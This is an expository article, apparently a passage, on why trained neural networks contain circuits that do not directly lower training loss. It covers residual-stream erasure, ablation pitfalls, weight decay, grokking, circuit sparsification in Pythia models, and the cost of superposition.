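# Circuits that do not directly reduce training loss: capacity management and feature interference in neural networks

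## What does it mean for a circuit not to reduce training loss?

Training adjusts a neural network's weights to improve its predictions on a large body of data. Yet mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, has repeatedly found parts that don't obviously help with those predictions. Some cancel what another part has just produced, and others can be removed without making the predictions much worse. One family of explanations is that these parts help manage the network's limited room for carrying information from one stage to the next. Pieces of information that share this room interfere with one another, so a part that clears room or reduces interference could be useful without contributing directly to a prediction. Other explanations hold that at least some of these parts do nothing useful and exist because of how training works.

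The claim that a circuit "does not reduce the training loss" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. We need some terms to tell them apart.

### How a transformer carries information

Nearly all of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of a few hundred numbers in a small model and more than ten thousand in a large one. A stack of layers then modifies each vector. Attention layers, each made of several attention heads, move information between positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), each made of hundreds or thousands of neurons, process every position separately. Finally,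 a matrix called the unembedding converts each vector into one score per possible next token, called that token's logit, and the logits determine the probabilities. Heads, neurons and whole layers are all components, meaning parts that one can study or remove on their own.

No layer overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at a given position is simply a sum,

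$$r = e + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

with $e$ the token's initial vector and $c_i$ the output of component $i$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A component reads from the stream by multiplying it with one weight matrix and writes to it by adding the product of another; the two verbs mean nothing more than that. Since only addition happens in between, one can multiply the output weights of an early component directly by the input weights of a late one. The product is a virtual weight, the effective connection between the two, however many layers separate them.

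Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, whatever one writes stays there until the end unless a later component writes its negative. Space in the stream is also scarce. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one, as do the neurons in later layers that might use their results. In 2021 they had only hints that some heads and neurons clear out what earlier ones have written, and they called this supposed role memory management.

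The stream carries features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as that the text is French or that the current word is the second half of a name. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and its strength to how far the activation vector extends along that direction. This definition is loose. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reserves the word for units that do not decompose into simpler independent factors, and builds circuits out of features and the weights between them. Experimenters mostly use a coarser definition of a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, because the parts they can switch off are heads and neurons. The difference matters when one head takes part in several computations, because switching it off damages all of them.

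A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. Networks can represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap. This is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated in small artificial networks whose input features were rarely active. The price is interference. A readout along one feature's direction also picks up every overlapping feature that is active on the same input, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, put it in their survey of the subject. They also give a formula for a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

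$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the sum runs over all features, including $i$. A feature that overlaps with no other feature has a capacity of 1. If it overlaps with just one neighbour, both have unit length, and their dot product is 0.3, its capacity drops to 1/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.92. How much this small drop hurts depends on how large the neighbour's value gets.

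### Loss, ablation and two kinds of effect

The training loss is the average prediction error on the training data. For a language model, the error at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Toy models often use squared error instead, which makes the arithmetic easier. Many training runs minimise a training objective, which is the loss plus explicit penalties. A common penalty is weight decay, which grows with the sum of the squared weights.

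The loss is computed for the whole network, not for each head or neuron, so researchers estimate one component's contribution by ablating it. They replace its output with something uninformative and measure how much worse the predictions become. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation), and the choice affects the result. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one late head of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and looked at the tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. Zero ablation shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, and resample ablation did so on about 91%. The last step before the unembedding divides the stream by a measure of its length, so shrinking the stream increases the effect of whatever remains on the logits. Part of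 the measured effect of an ablation can therefore come from this rescaling rather than from removing what the component does.

A component can influence the output along two routes, either by its own contribution or by changing what later components do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give this an exact form. Write $y(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$, and replace the output of component $Z$ with some other value $z'$. Then

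$$\text{total effect} = y(x \mid Z = z') - y(x)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = y(x \mid Z = z',\ \text{all other components as in the intact run}) - y(x)$$

In a transformer, the direct effect takes little compute to calculate. Because the residual stream is a sum, the calculation only requires passing the change in the component's output through the unembedding, with the normalising factor held constant. Calculating the total effect requires rerunning all the later layers.

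In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. A missing direct effect is therefore normal for an early layer and is not enough to identify a component as housekeeping. An early layer supplies later layers with information that the answer depends on, whereas a housekeeping component would supply none and would only help other components work better.

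### Five readings of the phrase

"This circuit does not reduce the training loss" can mean that the circuit

- (a) has no direct effect on the output, but has a total effect through other components;
- (b) has no effect on average or when removed alone, but has one on rare inputs or once a redundant partner is gone;
- (c) lowers the training objective without lowering the training loss;
- (d) has no effect at all;
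- (e) raises the loss, and training has left it in place.

Numbers make (a) concrete. Suppose an early component has written a vector of length 2 to the stream, another component has used it, and nothing later needs it. The vector is stale. Further up, a later component reads the value $x$ of some unrelated feature along a unit direction $u$. The direction of the stale vector, $v$, overlaps with $u$ by 0.3, so the reading comes out as

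$$u \cdot (x\,u + 2v) = x + 0.3 \times 2 = x + 0.6$$

If the correct answer is $x$ and the later component passes its reading on unchanged, the stale vector adds (0.3 × 2)² = 0.36 to the squared error. If a component in between reads the stale vector and writes $-2v$ to erase it, the later component's reading returns to $x$, which removes the 0.36 of error.

We assume that the final readout depends only on what the later component writes, in a direction perpendicular to $v$. If we ablate the eraser and freeze the later component at its normal output, $2v$ stays in the stream but doesn't change the answer, so the direct effect is zero. If we let the later component respond, the error rises from 0 to 0.36, which is the total effect. An analyst who looked only at direct effects would conclude that the eraser is useless, although without it the network would be wrong on every input that carries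 the stale vector. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) measured a case of erasure in a four-layer language model. They define erasure by the same sequence: one component writes, others read its output, and an erasing component removes that output by reading it and writing the negative.

The example relies on assumptions that may not hold in a real network. Erasing the stale vector is worthwhile only if the vector varies from input to input. If it were the same on every input, the later component could subtract a constant 0.6 instead. If $v$ pointed slightly towards some token's unembedding direction, the eraser would have a direct effect on the output. That effect might lower the right answer's score, and the eraser would then look like a component that works against the prediction.

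Stale output in the residual stream also does no harm unless a later component reads in a direction that overlaps with it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes small transformers trained to sort, in which the experimenters deleted the first attention layer's output from the residual stream as soon as the first MLP had read it. The predictions generally held up, though the exceptions include five of the trained networks. Where they held up, the output was stale, and the network had been carrying it apparently without much harm.

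Rarity is enough to turn (a) into (b). If the stale vector appears on 1% of inputs and the later component applies the best constant correction, leaving the vector in place raises the average loss by 0.36 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0036. That is a hundredth of the increase on the inputs where the vector appears. Real components show the same dilution. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) identified single neurons that are active almost only on French text. In a 70-million-parameter model, fixing one such neuron at zero raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average and left other kinds of text nearly unaffected. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rise was 0.2%. If French made up 1% of the test text, even the 8% rise would shrink to less than 0.1% overall, which one could easily mistake for no effect.

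Redundancy also produces (b). When two components can each do the whole job, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both does severe damage. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that ablation studies consistently find substantial redundancy among attention heads, and argues that it is functional because it lets a model keep working when individual parts fail. McGrath and colleagues found redundancy more puzzling. Ablation never happens to a model in use, so spare capacity that protects against it looks like a waste of parameters. They conjectured that it might help during training, if training itself occasionally breaks components. Their objection seems right as far as it goes, since a network can survive an ablation without its spare parts being there for that purpose.

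Redundancy also makes single ablations hard to interpret. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a backup that is dormant in the intact network can look identical to an irrelevant component when components are scored one at a time, and the difference appears only after the main component is removed. Even then, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) criticizes earlier work for relying on a single deletion, which gives only one point on a curve and so cannot distinguish a component that switches on after the deletion from one that was always responding in proportion to its input.

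*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats non-additive ablation effects, where the damage from a joint removal differs from the sum of the separate damages, as the signature of redundancy. The stale vector example gives some reason for caution. Suppose two erasers each remove half of the vector. Ablating either one alone leaves a vector of length 1 and an error of 0.09. Ablating both gives an error of 0.36, twice the sum of the separate errors, even though neither eraser is a backup for the other. The whole excess arises because the error grows with the square of the vector's length.

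Weight decay gives (c) a concrete meaning. Suppose a network must multiply some value by 6. A single weight of 6 contributes 36 to the sum of squared weights. Two parallel components with a weight of 3 each contribute 9 + 9 = 18 and produce the same output, so the loss is the same but the objective, which includes the weight penalty, is lower. Ablating one of the pair in the finished network halves the output and raises the loss. The extra component therefore reduces the loss compared with the ablated network, but not compared with the network that training could have produced with a single component of weight 6. An ablation makes only the first comparison.

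Complete inertness, (d), is close to impossible to establish for a component that produces output. The claim covers all inputs and all combinations with other components, and an experimenter can test only some of them. A null result therefore does not rule out an effect on untested inputs or combinations. The exception is a neuron that stays at zero on every training example, which is inert as far as the training loss is concerned.

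Tolerated harm, (e), is probably the best understood case, though it sounds the strangest. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, every feature in superposition adds some noise to the readings of its neighbours. Gurnee and colleagues call this interference "loss-increasing". The networks still store the extra features because leaving them out would raise the loss more than the noise does. The harm is only one effect of a weight, and training cannot remove it while keeping the weight's other effects. Interference weights, which are virtual weights that exist only because features share dimensions, are either harmful in this way or, at best, irrelevant.

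The evidence that some whole components increase loss on average is weaker than it first appears. Rushing and Nanda found that ablating a head improved the model's predictions on some tokens, but this doesn't show that the head is harmful on average. With zero ablation, the normalising step alone can also produce such an improvement.

A capacity-management circuit that works therefore does reduce the training loss, but through other components, as the eraser does. Training can favour it for this reason, because the gradient of the loss includes every path through the network, not only the direct one. For (a) and (b), then, the puzzle is mostly about measurement and attribution, since the benefit exists and can be found by ablating the right combinations of components on the right inputs. For (c), (d) and (e), better measurement will not reveal a hidden advantage in loss over a network without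 the structure, so the question is how the structure arose and why training didn't remove it.

### Six candidate explanations

The hypotheses on offer overlap, and a single circuit could fit several of them.

*Freeing room* is the idea that some components manage memory by erasing stale content so that later components can reuse the dimensions. At least one group has found this plausible enough to build in by hand. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a transformer with two streams instead of one. One stream is a scratchpad from which every sublayer can erase whatever lies along a learned direction. In an ordinary residual stream, that content would stay buried under later writes.

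*Correcting interference* means restoring feature values that overlap has distorted, before later layers use them. The toy networks do a very simple version of this with a negative bias followed by a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero), which discards small spurious readings. Erasing the stale vector in the example both clears room and corrects interference, so the erasure alone does not show which hypothesis is right. Clearing room helps only if something later writes to the vacated direction, whereas correcting interference helps as soon as a later component reads in an overlapping direction, even if nothing new is written.

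A third possibility is *regulating other components*. A circuit might set the overall norm of the residual stream, give an attention head something harmless to attend to when it has nothing to contribute, or limit the confidence of the final prediction. This can help even when no content is stale and no feature value is wrong.

*Redundancy* and *weight economy*, mentioned under (b) and (c), are stronger claims as explanations than as observations. Explaining a duplicate by redundancy means claiming that it exists because having a duplicate is useful at some point in training, if not afterwards. Explaining a structure by weight economy means claiming that it exists because it lets the network reach the same loss with smaller weights, which implies that the structure should depend on the penalty.

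The last candidate is that the structure is a *by-product* of how training or compression works and has no function of its own. Rushing and Nanda give a reason to take this seriously. When they first saw later parts of a model compensate for an ablated head, they assumed the model had learned to do this. They then traced part of the repair, up to around 30% on average, to the normalising step before the unembedding, which rescales the residual stream whatever caused the change. They did not claim the same for the rest of the repair.

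## How can training create or keep structure that does not lower the loss?

If part of a network has no function, its survival needs explaining. Most large training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight it covers a little at each step. Useless structure should therefore fade if the gradient of the loss does not counteract this shrinkage in its weights. Whether it fades before the run ends depends on the training settings.

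### How long does an unused weight last?

Developers typically train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps the decay separate from the gradient step ("decoupled" weight decay). At every step, each weight $w$ changes by the rule

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w \;-\; \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays at zero, only the first term is left, and after $t$ steps the weight has been multiplied by about $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. It therefore halves every $\ln 2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or about 23,000 steps with $\eta$ = 0.0003 and $\lambda$ = 0.1, ordinary values for a language model. A neuron affects the output through the product of an input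 weight and an output weight, so if both shrink at this rate, the product halves in about 11,600 steps.

Weight decay removes much of the structure that falls out of use early in training but leaves most of what falls out of use late, because developers normally lower the learning rate during training and the decay slows down with it. The larger Pythia models discussed below trained for 143,000 steps. On the figures above, a weight that was unused for the whole run would shrink to 1.4% of its starting value if the learning rate stayed constant. If $\eta$ instead fell linearly to zero, the same weight would end at 12%, and a weight that lost its gradient halfway through the run would keep 58% of the value it had at that point.

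Weight decay can leave useless circuits in place however long training runs. Developers often exempt biases and the scale parameters of normalisation layers from decay. Shrinking all the weights that feed a normalisation layer by the same factor doesn't change the layer's output, because the layer rescales its input. If a useless circuit shares a weight with a useful one, the gradient from the useful circuit keeps that weight from decaying away, so the useless circuit also survives.

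The division by $\sqrt{v}$ adds a less obvious exception, because it makes the size of the gradient step depend on how consistent the gradient is and hardly at all on how large it is. Decay and gradient balance when $\lambda|w| = |m|/\sqrt{v}$. For a weight of 0.05 and $\lambda$ = 0.1, the right-hand side needs to be only 0.005, so an average gradient that is half a percent of the typical single-batch gradient can be enough to keep the weight at that size. A benefit that small would probably not show up in an ablation.

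A weight whose gradient averages exactly zero still does not settle at zero if the gradient varies randomly from batch to batch. The random steps balance the decay and keep the weight fluctuating with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, or 0.04, roughly the size of a typical starting weight. Decay still removes the old pattern, but one can't recognise unused weights by their size.

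### What weight decay selects for

Weight decay can also shape structure. The clearest case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on unseen data for a long time, and then rather suddenly does well. The training loss is already close to zero by then, so reducing training error explains little of the improvement.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They worked out the learned algorithm from the weights and activations. The network represents each number as a set of angles at five frequencies and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. The answer at which the five resulting waves peak together gets the highest logit.

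Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could follow the general and memorising solutions separately through training. Their restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the logits, so it measures how well the general algorithm works on its own. Their excluded loss removes only those frequencies and, on the training data, measures how well the network does from memorised answers. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised. From then until epoch 9,400, the general algorithm was forming, although training and test loss hardly moved. The excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the sum of squared weights went down. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the test loss dropped suddenly and the sum of squared weights fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup and attribute it to weight decay removing what was left of the memorising solution.

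Their settings ($\eta$ = 0.001, $\lambda$ = 1) give an unused weight a half-life of 693 steps, and one epoch was one step because each step used the whole training set. Over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, a weight without any gradient would have shrunk to 0.03% of its starting value. At the end of that period the memorising solution was apparently still strong enough to spoil the test predictions, so the gradient must have been maintaining it. Cleanup then removed this solution, which still worked on the training data, because an alternative with a lower weight-decay penalty had become available.

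*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) defines a circuit as more efficient if it produces logits of a given size with a smaller parameter norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). Efficiency matters because a network that gets every training example right can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits, but this requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A memorising circuit has to store each additional example, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows, whereas a general algorithm covers new examples without a larger parameter norm. At some critical training set size, the two should be equally efficient.

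To test this, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and compared them with networks in which the trigonometric algorithm accounted for over 95% of the logits' norm. For logits of a fixed size, the parameter norm required for memorisation rose with the size of the training set, but the norm required for the general algorithm did not. Both norms varied a good deal with the random seed.

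The account also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a subset of the data below the critical size, memorisation can fit that subset with a smaller weight norm than the general algorithm needs. The general algorithm should then fade, even though it still answers every training example correctly. Varma and colleagues observed this effect and call it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell to near zero once the subset was small enough, and the strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. This is strong evidence for selection by the objective, since training dismantled a circuit that made no mistakes on the training data.

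In a simplified model with two fixed circuits of adjustable strength, Varma and colleagues show that the losing circuit can either disappear or only shrink, depending on how steeply a circuit's output grows with its weights. We can see why by extending the earlier example of multiplying a value by 6, so that each path is a chain of up to three weights that multiply together. The table gives the smallest sum of squared weights for each arrangement.

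| Weights in each path | One path | Two parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 12.5 |

With one weight per path, the weight-decay penalty is lower when the paths share the output. Even a path that needs twice the norm for the same output still produces a fifth of the total when the penalty is at its minimum. With three weights per path, the penalty is lower when one path produces all the output, and the less efficient path produces none. Weight decay can therefore favour duplicates or remove them. Real networks sometimes end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets somewhat larger than their estimate of the critical size, and at least 6 clearly finished with middling test accuracy, 83% in one example.

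Later work broadly supports this account. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases in networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off units) to compose the elements of a mathematical group. The phases can be short. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), a transformer trained on the same addition task fitted its training data by about step 800 and reached full test accuracy at step 1,939. Xu's single-author preprint, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), reports grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in 1 of 24 without it. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents efficiency under weight decay as an explanation of grokking.

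The one run without weight decay points to a gap in the explanation that Varma and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier experiments had also shown grokking without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues can only guess that gradient descent has some further bias in the same direction as weight decay. They also modelled only one constraint, the parameter norm, and left out the limited capacity of the activations and the interference between circuits.

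Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, revise the picture more substantially. They trained small networks on addition modulo 31 with different optimizers. Every network that grokked learned the same trigonometric algorithm, but the number of neurons that carried it varied widely. They estimate the effective number from the norms $a_j$ of the neurons' outgoing weights:

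$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

With Adam, the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer was about 154 out of 256, and about 84 neurons had almost no outgoing weight. The network used nearly all of its neurons at first, and the circuit shrank during the delay before test accuracy rose. Rescaling the gradients so that every neuron's gradient was equally large raised the effective number to 254. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, but training loss and parameter norm stayed within a few percent of their earlier values, so the weight penalty does not explain why training produced the smaller circuit.

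According to Sager and colleagues, a neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large relative to the rest of its update, such as weight decay. Their reference runs used an older, coupled form of decay, which adds the decay term to the gradient before Adam divides the gradient by its recent magnitude. As a result, a weight that gets little gradient from the loss shrinks much faster than it would under decoupled decay.

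After learning addition, networks with concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast as networks with distributed ones, largely by using the neurons that had been nearly unused. Training on addition alone could not have selected for this speedup, so a benefit that appears later is poor evidence that a structure exists because of that benefit.

### A circuit that shrinks while performance holds

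Something similar happens in language models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks the circuit for subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten Pythia-410M models with different random seeds. The task is to prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". All the models learned it within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps. Afterwards, the ten smaller models' median accuracy fell from 96.9% to 91.7%, but the average margin by which they preferred the right verb stayed about the same. Pythia-1B behaved similarly.

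To measure the size of the circuit, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject's position by a gradient-based estimate of how much each supports the right verb. They then counted how many of the top neurons were needed to pass two tests. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages must remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with their activations on the partner sentence, which differs only in the subject's number, must move the preference at least halfway to its value on that sentence. They tried only powers of two and interpolated between them, so small differences in the count mean little.

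In the eight smaller models that trained without problems, the count fell from 345–766 neurons at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end of training, though not always steadily.

| Run | Step 2,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 410M, seed 3 (loss spike) | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410M, seed 4 (loss spike) | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |
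| 1B | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |

In the ordinary runs, the later sets of neurons are mostly subsets of the earlier ones. In seeds 3 and 4, however, the training loss spiked and the number of neurons jumped at the same point, around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. None of seed 3's 12 neurons from step 50,000 were among the 30 at the end. Seed 3 kept its ability through the spike, and enough training remained for the new circuit to become concentrated. Seed 4 lost much of its ability and relearned it with a diffuse circuit, but training ended before that circuit became concentrated.

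Yao and colleagues suspect that the early circuit forms by chance out of features that help, and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. They do not establish what drives this sequence. Weight decay is an obvious candidate, because the route from subject to verb runs through many weights in a row, and in that case weight decay penalises concentration less. Unequal gradients of the kind that Sager and colleagues studied would also favour concentration. Measuring how much each contributes would require retraining with different amounts of weight decay.

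Another possibility is that the neurons became more useful for something else. Performance on agreement stayed roughly level, but the models' overall loss presumably kept falling, and a circuit that uses fewer neurons leaves more room for other features. If so, the shrinkage did reduce the training loss, but not on the sentences that test agreement. The two runs with loss spikes are at least evidence against explanations that depend on conditions at the start of training, since seed 3 went through the same sequence again more than halfway through its run.

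The sparse circuit that Yao and colleagues extracted from the fully trained Pythia-1B has 18 neurons and one attention head, but five of those neurons work against the correct verb form. They might moderate the prediction, or they might be there for reasons unrelated to subject-verb agreement.

### Neurons that share without needing to

Random initialisation can create structure that looks like a response to limited capacity. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and the usual explanation is that the network has more features than neurons. Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that polysemantic neurons can arise even when neurons outnumber features. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises their result: random initialisation makes a constant fraction of features collide, which can produce these neurons. Regularisation and noise during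 training also contribute to polysemanticity.

As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose a penalty on the sum of absolute weights pushes each feature onto the single neuron that started with the strongest weight for it. If 100 features land at random on 400 neurons, about 22 will share a neuron with another feature. If two features share a neuron with the same sign, the network confuses them whenever either is active, so the gradient strongly favours separating them. If they have opposite signs and a ReLU follows the readout, each comes out correctly on its own, and errors arise only when both are active. This happens on one input in 10,000 if the features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs.

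Moving one of the two features to a free neuron would remove even this error. But during the move, the feature would be split between two neurons, and the absolute values of a vector of length 1 split equally sum to 1.41 instead of 1. If the penalty on this sum outweighs the small gain in accuracy, the features keep sharing a neuron even though another is free.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when no features overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that this happens whenever perpendicular feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. Neither result shows how common unforced sharing is in language models, where features very probably outnumber neurons. But a polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence that a network is short of capacity, and even weaker evidence that another component manages the shortage.

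### Circuits that outlast their usefulness

A circuit might also be useful early in training but not later. While it is the best available way to make some prediction, its benefit justifies the weights and capacity it uses. Once a better circuit makes the same prediction, the old one may no longer help enough to justify them, and it would be left over from earlier in training.

The form of the loss makes this plausible. The gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the old circuit raises $p$ to 90%, the gradient is 0.1. When a better circuit raises it to 99%, the gradient drops to 0.01. That prediction then does a tenth as much to maintain the old circuit, while weight decay continues unchanged. With Adam, the effect depends on how much gradient noise the same weights receive from other predictions.

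The closest thing to an observed leftover is an attention head in layer 15 of Pythia-1B. Early in training, it was the main head carrying information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. Its score, the lower of its results on the two tests, fell from 51% at step 5,000 to 3.9% at the end of training. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had overtaken it, and most of the neurons that worked with the old head gradually shifted to the new one. Yao and colleagues did not examine whether the old head had come to be used for other tasks or whether its weights had shrunk. The remaining 3.9% could be left over from a mechanism the model no longer uses, or it could be a small contribution that still helps.

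Networks trained on modular addition may also contain such structure. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five key frequencies from the trained network's logits, the loss fell by 70%, from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁷. The removed part had therefore been raising the loss very slightly. Some of it may be left over from the memorising phase, but it could just as well be imprecision in the trigonometric algorithm, since the neurons only approximate the products the algorithm needs. Nobody seems to have traced its origin.

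There is no direct evidence of leftovers in language models so far. Direct evidence would be a circuit whose removal raises the loss at one point in training but makes no difference at a later point, when the circuit is still in place. Judging by the decay arithmetic, leftovers are more likely among circuits that fell out of use late in a run, after the learning rate had dropped.

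## What does it cost when features share dimensions?

A circuit that only reduces interference is useful if the interference would otherwise do more damage than losing the weights and capacity the circuit uses. Its usefulness therefore depends on how much damage interference does and how much of that damage a network can avoid just by arranging its weights well. Researchers can calculate both in small artificial networks because they choose the features.

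### Signal and cross-talk

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to pass $d$ features through a layer with only $m$ dimensions and recover them on the other side. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The network reads that feature back by taking the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$, adding a bias $b_i$ and setting negative results to zero. The loss is the squared error of $x'$, with each feature weighted by its importance.

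Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading of feature $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j$$

The first term is the signal. The rest is cross-talk from the other features, which some readings must contain when features outnumber dimensions. If all the directions have length 1, their overlaps obey

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

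The bound follows from the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, the matrix of all dot products. Its diagonal entries are all one, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal, giving $m(d/m)^2 = d^2/m$. Subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal gives the bound.

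When a layer has many more features than dimensions, two feature directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.016. Each overlap is tiny, but every feature overlaps with many others. With ten times as many features as dimensions, an average feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 9. If all the features varied independently and by the same amount, the cross-talk in an average reading would have at least nine times the variance of the signal.

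A better linear readout, which chooses its own directions, reduces this error but doesn't make sharing worthwhile when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Shi and colleagues show that every linear readout of $d$ such features from $m$ dimensions leaves a total error of at least $d - m$ times the variance of one feature. A network can match this minimum without superposition by keeping $m$ features and replacing the other $d - m$ with their averages. Any gain from sharing dimensions must therefore come from a nonlinear readout or from features that are correlated or unequal.

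*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that random directions come within 0.05% of the lower bound on cross-talk, so closeness to the bound is not a sign that training has packed the features well. The paper uses a version of the bound that covers any linear readout scaled to read each feature at its true size. It also reports measurements of 40 released matrices, mostly decoders of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into a large set of rarely active directions. All 40 had more cross-talk than random directions, from 0.6% to 20% above the bound. When autoencoders were trained with the same recipe on a model with random weights, the excess fell below 0.7% in all ten layers compared. The extra cross-talk therefore reflects something the model had learned, and it arises because some directions are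 more crowded than others.

### A budget of dimensions

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats a layer's dimensions as a limited resource divided among features. Each feature's capacity $C_i$ is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. If the features are independent and equally variable, $C_i$ is the squared correlation between the feature's value and its linear readout, which is the share of the readout's variance that comes from the feature itself. The capacities add up to at most $m$, the number of dimensions, because linear readouts can together explain no more than $m$ features' worth of variance.

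The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120° to one another. Each pair has a dot product of −1/2. Counting every pair in both orders, the squared overlaps add up to 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, exactly the lower bound. With a squared overlap of 1 with itself and 1/4 with each of the others, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and together they use up both dimensions. With no bias, the network does the following:

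| Active features | Readings before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One, with value $t$ | $t$, $-t/2$, $-t/2$ | $t$, 0, 0 |
| Two, both with value $t$ | $t/2$, $t/2$, $-t$ | $t/2$, $t/2$, 0 |
| Three, all with value $t$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, but two active features weaken each other. Three equally active features cancel completely, so $h$ is the same as for an empty input and no decoder could distinguish the two inputs.

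Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the bad cases occur. If each of the three features is independently active on 5% of inputs, exactly one is active on 13.5% of inputs, and two or three are active on only 0.7%. The average squared error, summed over the features, is then about 0.001. If the network instead gave two features a dimension each and replaced the third with its average, the error would be 0.016.

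### How a network lowers the cost

Sparse activation only helps this much because of the ReLU. Shi and colleagues analyze an even smaller case, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. Each has the value 1 with probability $p$ and is otherwise 0. The ReLU readout errs only when both are active, so the expected total squared error is $2p^2$. Dropping one feature and always reading it as zero gives an expected error of $p$, which is larger than $2p^2$ whenever $p$ is below one half. But the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features become. When only one feature is active, a linear readout produces cross-talk on the other, which the ReLU removes.

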